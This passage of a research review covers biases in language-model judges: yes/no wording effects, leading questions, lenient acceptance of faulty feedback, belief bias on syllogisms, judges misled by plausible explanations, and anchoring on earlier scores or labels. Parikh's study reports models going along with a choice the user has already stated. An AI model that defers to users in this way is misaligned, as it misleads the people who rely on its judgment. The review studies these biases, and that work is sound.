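In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 14 model judges. The judges assessed whether answers were truthful, whether texts were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether a chatbot had given real help with a forbidden request. Each judge got every item in a positive and a negative wording, such as "is the answer truthful" and "is the answer not truthful", and gave a one-sentence reason before its verdict.

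The table shows seven of the judges. The middle column is the share of items on which the judge gave the same answer to both questions, contradicting itself. The last column is the net yes-bias, which is twice the acquiescence score that Hwang and colleagues report.

| Judge | Same word to both questions | Net yes-bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −0.36 |
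| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.02 |

Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on two thirds of the items, more than a judge that flipped a coin would. It had no net bias because it said "yes" to both questions about as often as it said "no" to both. Qwen 2.5 3B mostly erred in one direction, saying "no" to both questions on nearly half of the items.

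The larger judges did much better, but they still gave contradictory verdicts on between one in 18 and one in 13 items. Chance variation explains little of this, because GPT-5-mini gave different verdicts on only 0.8% of items when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. In one case, GPT-5 assessed a chatbot's reply to a request for a plan to steal from a charity. It answered no when asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance, because the reply was too vague. It also answered no when asked whether the reply avoided concrete guidance, because the reply described a specific tactic.

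Hwang and colleagues conclude that Llama judges lean toward agreement and OpenAI judges toward rejection. Their results do point in those directions, but the leanings are small for every model except Qwen 2.5 3B, and the task had about as much influence as the model. The grammar and toxicity tasks pushed judges about 3 points toward "yes" on their scale, and the other two tasks pushed them about 3 points toward "no", so a developer can't safely infer a judge's leaning on a new task from its model family.

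Negative questions are also harder. In the logic questions from Hasan and colleagues, average accuracy was 69.9% for "Is it correct that" and 56.0% for "Is it incorrect that". So some of the contradictions found by asking a question both ways come from mishandling the negative version, and a judge that only sees the positive version would not make those mistakes.

### Word, position and verdict

A judge that is biased toward "no" may favour the word itself or whichever option the prompt lists last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, distinguished between these explanations using 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas, on which earlier researchers had found a much stronger yes-no bias in models than people's sensitivity to framing would suggest. For each dilemma, Huang asked the models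 whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it.

One of four things that can affect the answer is the model's stance, meaning what it actually favours. Huang measured this with ratings on numerical scales to avoid "yes" or "no" answers.

The next two are the position of the options and the words themselves. To separate them, Huang asked each pair of questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the net yes-bias was −0.91 with "yes" first, which means that it said "no" to almost everything. With "no" first, the bias was about −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the pull of the word "no". Half the difference between them, −0.21, is the pull of the last position. (Huang flags this result because the model gave fewer usable answers than planned.)

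The fourth is a preference for the affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter expresses it. A yes/no question can't separate this from a preference for the word "yes", so Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for the affirmative. With its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-5.6-Luna had a net bias of −0.08 in the yes/no format, but a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict in the lettered one. Other pairs of labels gave similar results.

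Huang argues that the usual check therefore passes some of the models with the largest hidden bias. A judge that looked balanced with yes/no answers may show a bias when a developer switches it to lettered options. But if the judge will only answer "yes" or "no", the −0.08 is the figure that describes its verdicts.

The size of the bias also depended on the dilemma. A model's answers to the two questions agreed when it clearly favoured one course of action, but differed widely when it was close to undecided. If grading works the same way, testing a judge on obviously good and obviously bad answers will understate its bias on borderline ones, where developers most depend on the judge.

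Huang instead lets the model state its decision in its own words and has a second model classify the statement. Of 23,035 such statements, 97.5% contained a clear decision, and two classifying models from different developers agreed on 99.3% of the statements they both scored. The decisions also correlated strongly with the numerical ratings, typically at 0.87. The method requires an extra model call for each verdict, and models may give vague statements more often when grading than when choosing between two clear options in a dilemma.

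### Questions that suggest their own answer

"Is it not correct that the answer is 12?" has the same literal meaning as "Is it incorrect that the answer is 12?", but people often use it to invite agreement. Hasan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% when they replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in such questions. The lower figure is far below chance, so the model wasn't guessing. It probably took "yes" to mean "yes, it is correct", as many people would. The sensible remedy is to keep such questions out of judge prompts.

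In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) studied a more common way of inviting agreement. The study gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat, and tested both options in each so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The models said "yes" an average of 48% of the time to questions worded like "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"

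If models were deferring to the user, they would agree more with a confident user than with a hesitant one. One possible explanation is that a model can accept both that Luna might be better and that Willow might be better without contradicting itself. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap was still about 21 points when the question was "Should I go with Luna?", which fits this explanation less well.

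In five of the six model families that Parikh traced over time, older models agreed at least as often when the question included "right?" as when it was asked plainly, while newer models agreed less often. The newer models seem to resist that phrase but still go along with a preference the user states. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the plain question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

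Parikh's results also show that the measured effect of "right?" depends heavily on the baseline. It lowered agreement by 1.4 points on average when the plain question named both cats, and by 17 points when the plain question was "Should I go with Luna?" The same models therefore look balanced in the first comparison and strongly resistant in the second.

Everyday decisions have no right answer, so these shifts can't show whether suggestive wording makes models less accurate. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing QA* with legal, financial and medical cases labelled by experts. In one case, someone wants to sue a shop that has closed, and the correct label is courts. In the multiple-choice version, nine open models were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question was neutral. When the question named the right label, as in "Is this a courts question?", accuracy was 70% to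 90%. When it suggested a wrong one, such as consumer law, accuracy was 48% to 62%.

Naming a wrong label in the question lowered accuracy more than drawing attention to facts that favoured it. Mistral 7B was right 27.5% of the time when the question named a wrong label, and 85.2% of the time when a neutral question drew attention to such facts. This suggests that asking a judge "Is the mistake in step three?" is riskier than neutrally asking it to find any mistake, although Kim and colleagues tested classification, not grading.

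Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes/no variant of any case correctly. This is a strict test, because each case had about 60 variants. A model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only about 4% of the time. The average accuracy on yes/no questions, 52% to 61%, is more informative, as guessing would give 50%.

### Judges that accept nearly everything

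In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, National University of Singapore, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged all of the feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it wrong. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback.

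Judges like these look accurate because wrong feedback was rare. A judge that accepts 96% of correct feedback and catches 25% of wrong feedback is right about 91% of the time, but a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Filtering with the first judge would reduce the share of wrong feedback only from 7.5% to about 6%.

Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. It could be acquiescence, leniency (accepting work when in doubt) or an inability to see the errors. Their experiment can't establish acquiescence, because they only asked the judge to label each piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid" and never asked the reverse question, whether the feedback was mistaken. An acquiescent judge would tend to say "yes" to that question too, even about correct feedback, while a lenient judge, or one that could not see the error, would say "no". The prompt may also have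 encouraged acceptance, since it attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and its worked example showed a judgment of "valid".

There is evidence for both of the other explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the wrong feedback, the highest rate of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the correct feedback, the lowest. By the usual measure of discriminability (how well a judge tells good from bad), that is no better than accepting 96% and catching 25%. Gemini was just stricter, so leniency accounts for much of the difference between judges. Such strictness is a problem when errors are rare, because at Gemini's rates about four in five rejections would be of correct feedback.

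A stricter threshold would not solve the whole problem, however, because all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the wrong feedback. Unless they all noticed those errors and accepted the feedback anyway, they could not detect some of the errors.

Not all model judges are lenient. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, a linguist classified the mistakes of two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and POLLUX. Accepting a wrong answer made up 21.9% of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes but only 2.6% of POLLUX's, and POLLUX more often marked a correct answer as incomplete. These percentages are shares of each judge's mistakes, not error rates, but they show that the two judges tend to err in different ways.

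Jain and colleagues found that combining judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the wrong feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected caught 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the correct feedback.

They had more success with correcting the total. If g is the true share of correct feedback, then:

share accepted = g × (acceptance rate for correct feedback) + (1 − g) × (acceptance rate for wrong feedback)

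Once human labels have been used to measure a judge's two acceptance rates, one can solve for g, the true share of correct feedback. If a judge accepts 96% of correct feedback and 75% of incorrect feedback, and it accepts 94.4% of a new model's feedback, then g is about 92.5%. Jain and colleagues fitted a version of this equation to all 14 judges at once, using human labels for five models, and estimated the share for a sixth to within 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that a judge's rates stay the same across models. It also corrects only the total, so a developer learns roughly how much of the feedback is wrong but not which pieces.

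## Syllogism experiments: belief bias and the grading of arguments

People often accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether they are too lenient or can't see the errors, which is also the question about judges. Most of the experiments use syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion.

### A true conclusion from a bad argument

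An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises and the conclusion don't have to be true in fact. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give this example:

All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers.

Many people call this argument valid, but changing the nouns shows that it isn't. All birds have eyes and all fish have eyes, but it does not follow that all fish are birds. The premises about petals don't establish that roses are flowers either, but people accept the argument because they already know the conclusion is true.

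Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, separated the effects of logic and belief. They gave students valid and invalid arguments, some of each with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. They made a believable conclusion unbelievable by swapping its terms, so that "some addictive things are not cigarettes", which is plainly true, became "some cigarettes are not addictive", which sounds false.

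Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones can't be, even though this conclusion is unbelievable. The premises don't support the more believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette.

In most of the experiments, the students read the premises in a short passage written like a news article, then said whether the conclusion followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. The table shows how often the 120 students in three experiments accepted each kind of argument. Evans pooled these results in *Deductive Reasoning*, a later textbook chapter.

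| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief clearly influenced the students. A believable conclusion raised acceptance by 33 percentage points for valid arguments and by 61 points for invalid ones. In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions, whether the arguments were valid or invalid.

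The pattern persisted when students saw the premises without the passage, and when nobody asked them to explain their answers. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that they should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and the first answer was almost no help in predicting the second. Of the 16 students who accepted the first argument, 9 accepted the second, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. So the students did not divide neatly into logical and illogical ones either.

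### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception and memory, can separate leniency from poor reasoning. It assumes that the judge perceives each argument as having a certain strength and accepts any argument whose perceived strength exceeds a threshold. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones, so the judge makes mistakes wherever the threshold lies.

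Let H be the share of valid arguments that a judge accepts and F the share of invalid ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A negative c means the judge leans toward accepting arguments, and a positive c means it leans toward rejecting them. When half of the arguments are valid, a judge with a d′ above 0 is most accurate with a c of 0.

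For believable conclusions, the pooled figures give d′ = 1.23 − 0.55 = 0.67 (before rounding) and c = −0.89. For unbelievable conclusions, they give d′ = 0.15 + 1.28 = 1.43 and c = +0.57. On the face of it, the students were much more willing to accept conclusions they believed (lower c) and worse at telling whether those conclusions followed (lower d′).

Until fairly recently, most theories of belief bias tried to explain the second effect. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept agreeable conclusions without much thought and check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. They also suggested that people misunderstand what "follows" means, and rely on belief when the premises neither prove a conclusion nor rule it out.

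The evidence for the second effect usually came from subtracting percentages. The acceptance rate for valid arguments was 46 points higher than for invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 18 points higher when it was believable. But percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. A judge with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0 accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the judge becomes more lenient, with a criterion of −1, it accepts 93% and 69%. The gap shrinks to 24 points, although the judge is just as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

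That cannot fully explain Evans and colleagues' results, because d′ adjusts for the bunching and still differs between their two columns. But d′ can also mislead when researchers calculate it from the pooled answers of different people. Trippas and colleagues give the example of two people who both have a d′ of 1. The stricter one accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the more lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Pooling their answers gives a d′ of only 0.76. If people's thresholds vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling could create a difference in discriminability that isn't present in any individual.

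Trippas and colleagues therefore reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies. Participants had rated their confidence as well as giving a verdict, which provides more information about their thresholds. Discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) take the same view in *Belief bias is response bias*.

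The dispute isn't quite settled. Other researchers who also reject subtracting percentages have found that belief affects discriminability, and Trippas and colleagues themselves report such an effect among people of higher cognitive ability. For people on average, though, the better evidence is that belief mostly shifts the criterion.

A judge may accept more arguments, valid and invalid, for a believable conclusion because it has lowered its threshold or because the conclusion makes every argument for it seem stronger. Both would produce the same acceptance rates, so a change in criterion doesn't necessarily mean a change in standards. Telling the judge to be stricter wouldn't necessarily fix the bias either. With criteria of −0.89 for believable conclusions and +0.57 for unbelievable ones, extra strictness would help with the conclusions the judge believes but make it even more unfair to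 those it doubts.

### Language models on syllogisms

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta et al., 2022), an early test of belief bias in language models, found that models often accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The bias also appears in later models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reported that most of the 14 models it tested reasoned better when logic agreed with intuition than when it did not.

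The largest of the recent tests covers only one of the four kinds of argument, valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 of these in Japanese and asked models whether each conclusion followed. GPT-5-mini was right 99.7% of the time, GPT-4o 79.5% and GPT-4-turbo 59.5%. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scored only 7.2%. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% at its medium reasoning setting and 69.2% at its lowest.

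The high scores show that a model can accept a valid argument for an implausible conclusion. The low scores are harder to interpret. The right answer is always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get full marks, and one that tended to answer "no" would do badly however believable the conclusions were. Nguyen and colleagues interpret one Japanese model's score of 11% as a tendency to favour believable conclusions even when they are invalid. But the benchmark contains no invalid arguments, and the same model often reached its length limit without giving a verdict.

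A follow-up on GPT-4o has the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues took 100 syllogisms that GPT-4o had got wrong and asked them again with different prompts. GPT-4o got 5% right with the original prompt, 76% when told to focus on the logic, and 87% when told to reason step by step. But it also got 65% right when the original question was put more politely. The polite wording gave no hint about logic, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to answer "yes".

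In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested all four kinds of argument, so their results can be properly compared with those for people. They gave ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families syllogisms about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table compares the pooled results for people with those for Qwen3-14B when it answered without writing out any reasoning.

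| Respondent and conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, believable | 89% | 71% | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| People, unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 1.43 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B, believable | 97% | 9% | 3.26 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B, unbelievable | 61% | 3% | 2.17 | +0.81 |

Qwen3-14B was far better at logic than the students, but its criterion shifted in the same direction as theirs and nearly as far. The students' mistakes were mainly accepting invalid arguments for things they believed. The model rarely did that, but it rejected 39% of the valid arguments for implausible conclusions. If it graded essays the same way, it would grade sound arguments for surprising conclusions too harshly and give little undeserved credit to arguments for popular ones.

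The difference in the model's discriminability is less certain than the shift in its criterion. The percentages imply that it wrongly rejected only two of 75 valid arguments with believable conclusions, and a couple more mistakes would have changed d′ noticeably. (Qwen2.5-32B accepted every argument of that kind. Since z(100%) is infinite, the formula gives no usable d′ for it at all.)

Bertolazzi and colleagues use a simpler measure, the content effect, which is the average of two differences in a model's accuracy. For valid arguments, the difference is accuracy on believable conclusions minus accuracy on unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, it is the reverse. The content effect was 0.213 for Qwen3-14B and 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B, and the same calculation gives 0.47 for people. When the models reasoned step by step, their content effects fell to 0.014 and 0.096.

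Like an average bias score, the content effect is about zero for a model that guesses at random. A shared competition on this problem in 2026 dealt with that by combining the measure with accuracy. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), one of the entries, gives the formula:

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy as its score, so a random guesser would score about 50%. Another entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), adds formal verification, in which a program checks the logical structure. This check doesn't depend on the argument's subject, so beliefs about cigarettes, for example, can't bias it. The approach is sensible for arguments with a clear logical form, which few essays have.

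### Validity and truth inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid, which gave them a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using statements the model called true or false.

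The directions for validity and plausibility were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The researchers also compared the validity direction with directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one category contains another. Those similarities were close to zero, which suggests that validity and plausibility don't overlap merely because both involve choosing between a positive and a negative label.

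They then added the plausibility direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model judged validity. In some of the later layers, this reversed most of its verdicts. Adding or subtracting the validity direction likewise changed which statements the model judged true.

Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects, but this correlation may partly result from the method. The researchers sorted arguments by the model's own verdicts. A biased model calls more of the believable arguments valid, which alone would tilt the validity direction toward plausibility. The experiment with the plausibility direction avoids this problem because that direction came from a separate task. It is therefore better evidence that a model's plausibility judgments can affect its validity judgments.

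The overlap can't fully explain the bias, because it was about as large when the models reasoned step by step, even though the bias then nearly disappeared. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the training data, but they did not test this. They reason that most valid arguments people write down have true premises, so a model rarely sees a valid argument with a false conclusion.

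Finally, they tried to remove the bias by adding a direction that separates the validity task from the plausibility task. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, spread more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions. That is fairer, but a developer who looked only at the content effect would greatly overestimate the model's improvement.

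### Judges that read plausible explanations

Judges often see an answer together with an explanation of why it is right. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanation changes the verdict. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong.

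Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. When each answer came with an ordinary explanation, they rejected 29.7%. The explanations also reduced the share of correct answers they rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

Cai and colleagues calculated discriminability and criterion for each judge. The ordinary explanations lowered the criterion by 0.39 on average, while discriminability rose by less than 0.1, which could be chance. The judges became more likely to accept answers, but no better at telling which were right. Most were already too lenient without explanations. The average rejection rates correspond to a criterion of about −0.46 without explanations and −0.84 with them. The most accurate criterion would have been slightly above zero, because more than half the answers were wrong.

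Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to a little under 57%, because the judges approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones. For a developer who uses a judge to catch errors, the increase in approved wrong answers matters much more.

Two controls help explain the shift. Explanations with no specific content made judges slightly stricter, and explanations that belonged to a different question made them much stricter, so the judges were responding to reasons for the particular answer, not just to extra text. The reasons did not have to be especially persuasive. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasion techniques, which lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by an average of 12.5 points, about the same as the 12.7 points for a plain explanation.

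Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from being persuaded by a wrong one. They answered a set of easy questions correctly 93% of the time, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected on that set from 84% to 77%.

Judges differed widely, which the averages do not show. Adding a plain explanation lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's rejection rate for wrong answers from 66.7% to 27.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 35.4% to 27.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a second dataset.

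This resembles the belief bias in the syllogism experiments, but the effect runs in the opposite direction, from the plausibility of the reasoning to the verdict on the conclusion. A closer counterpart in grading is what *BiasScope* (2026) calls fallacy-oversight bias, in which a judge sees that the final answer is correct and overlooks errors in the reasoning.

### Grading logic and grading truth

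Whether a judge should use its background knowledge depends on what it is grading. Suppose a logic student writes that all mammals can fly and whales are mammals, so whales can fly. If the task is to grade the logic, the answer deserves full marks, and a judge that deducts any because whales can't fly has made a mistake. Trippas and colleagues make the same point about courts of law, where an argument's form can matter regardless of whether one believes its conclusion.

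Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that antibiotics kill infectious agents, that flu is caused by an infectious agent, and that antibiotics will therefore cure the patient's flu. A judge checking medical advice should reject this argument because antibiotics don't work on viruses, even though the conclusion follows from the premises.

Signal detection theory makes the difference fairly precise. If a share p of the items are good, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the most accurate criterion is:

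c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Suppose that 80% of answers resembling the one under review are true. A judge with a d′ of 1 should then set its criterion at about −1.39, which is very lenient. A judge with a d′ of 2 should set it at about −0.69, because with better evidence it needs to rely less on what is usually true. So a judge grading truth should accept plausible answers more readily. In the syllogism experiment, however, half of the arguments with believable conclusions were valid, and so were half of those with unbelievable conclusions. The best criterion is therefore 0 for both groups, and using a different criterion for each is an error.

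Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case. If a judge knows that the theorem a student set out to prove is false, and the student started from accepted axioms, the proof must contain a mistake, because valid steps can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The judge is right to use that knowledge and look for the mistake. But knowing that a theorem is true doesn't establish that the proof is valid, as the argument about roses shows, so it is no reason to check the proof less carefully.

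Policy essays are harder to grade because a grader usually has to assess both the facts and the reasoning, and there may be no agreed answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes a test for such questions in which one copy of a model writes answers supporting each side and another copy scores them. In another version, each answer is a single word, such as "agree" or "disagree". Since these answers contain no argument, a judge that still prefers one side can't be responding to the quality of the argument.

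That test can reveal a preference, but it can't show how much the preference distorts the grading of real arguments. The design of Evans and colleagues could measure that distortion. A developer would need strong and weak essays for both a policy the judge favours and one it opposes, with human experts confirming that the quality is matched across the two policies. If the judge gives higher marks to both the strong and the weak essays on its own side, it is applying a more lenient criterion to that side. If it also distinguishes strong essays from weak ones less reliably there, it is assessing those essays less carefully, and adjusting the marks afterwards won't fix that.

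## Judge experiments with an earlier score or verdict in view

A model judge often sees an earlier judgment before giving its own. A revised draft may come with the previous draft's score, or a cheaper model may have already given a verdict on the work. A judge that scores several criteria in one response also sees its first score when it writes the second.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single response. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed less with the experts' when coherence came later in the list of criteria.

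A high correlation between two scores doesn't prove that the first influenced the second, because a judge might form one general impression of a summary and base both scores on it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this by having six cheap models score each criterion of student essays in a separate call. After accounting for essay quality, the correlation between criteria fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so roughly half of it came from scoring everything in one response. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a prompt lists the criteria also affects scores.

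### A low score on the previous draft

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how judges grade a revised draft when they see an earlier score. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for competent but unexceptional work and replaced any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges then graded each answer under three conditions: with no history, with a note that it was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and a random failing score (below 4.0 out of 5). About 96% of the calls produced a usable score.

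The table compares the prompt that included an earlier score with the one that contained no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
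| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically reliable for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though barely so for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B. Chance could explain both increases in acceptance. With only 20 answers, the size of the larger effects is also uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for Claude runs from −1.14 to −0.25.

Factual answers lost 0.34 points on average, summaries 0.32, creative writing 0.28 and code review only 0.05. The large drop for factual answers suggests that judges don't rely on an earlier score mainly where quality is a matter of taste. Scores also fell for answers that didn't start near the top of the scale. Among the 60 combinations of judge and answer with an average control score from 3.0 to just under 4.5, 50 went down, and the average change was −0.23.

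### Whether the value of the score matters

If a judge treats an earlier score as evidence, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower its own score more than a 3.9 does. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, using earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. GPT-4.1 gave the piece 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told the piece was a revision, and an average of 4.36 when also shown an earlier score.

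The researchers also examined the probability GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score. The probability of a 5 was 93% without any history and close to zero with any of the four earlier scores in the prompt. The researchers call this a threshold-like response, because the presence of a score mattered much more than its value. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and two larger Llama models hardly responded.

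This is thin evidence for a general rule. The first digit can't distinguish a 4.2 from a 4.6, so the method would miss a gradual response within that range. GPT-4.1 also behaved differently on a summary that the researchers used to test remedies. There its score averaged 4.25 without any history and 3.82 with an earlier score, and each extra point on the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. That is close to what a grader would produce by giving the earlier score a weight of 27%:

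0.73 × 4.25 + 0.27 × 2.48 = 3.77

Here 2.48 is the average of the four earlier scores. So the value of the earlier score mattered a lot for the summary, and the threshold-like response may be specific to the piece of creative writing.

Comparing different earlier scores isolates the effect of the number's value, because the rest of the prompt stays the same. But comparing the prompt that has an earlier score with either of the others doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because that prompt also includes an attempt number and lays out the history differently. "Attempt 4" suggests that the work has already failed three times, which might lower a score by itself. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that separating the causes would take a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. They also used only failing scores, so their experiment can't show whether a high earlier score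 raises the new one.

Neither of two remedies tried on the same summary eliminated the drop. Asking GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion step by step increased it from 0.43 points to 0.63. When the model was told to disregard earlier scores and revision history, the value of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the drop was still 0.46 points.

The warning also raised GPT-4.1's score without any history, from 4.25 to 4.50. As a result, its score with an earlier score in view rose from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark. A developer who looked only at that increase would wrongly conclude that the warning had reduced the bias.

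### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's original classifier, Llama 3 8B, had been right about half the time.

GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 messages the classifier had mislabeled. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label, 23.0% when told that the task was a revision, and 11.3% when it saw the classifier's wrong label.

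The researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the attached label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly on its own.

The warning worked better here than on the summary. With it, GPT-4.1 was right on 74.4% of the second group whether or not it saw a wrong label. But showing the wrong label still reduced the share of the classifier's own mistakes that GPT-4.1 corrected, from 29.7% to 22.5%.

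GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label for 65.8% of the classifier's mistakes, even when it wasn't shown the classifier's label. Hiding an earlier verdict therefore removes its direct influence but doesn't make the two models independent, because the same messages may be hard for both.

### Verdicts on other cases

Some systems show a judge past decisions on similar cases to keep its rulings consistent. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this practice in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, using refund and claim requests under written policies. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others, and showed it three nearly identical past cases with each request. Changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by 42 percentage points. Nothing else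 in the prompt changed, so this experiment isolates the effect of the earlier verdicts, unlike Kapetanovic and colleagues' main comparison.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. A request to refund a game after three hours of play probably looks worse beside three requests from players who stayed within a two-hour limit.

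The recorded decisions had a much smaller effect, 9 points, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect was also small for requests that were not close calls. The 42-point effect therefore occurred under unusually favourable conditions, although a system that retrieves the most similar past cases will sometimes create them.

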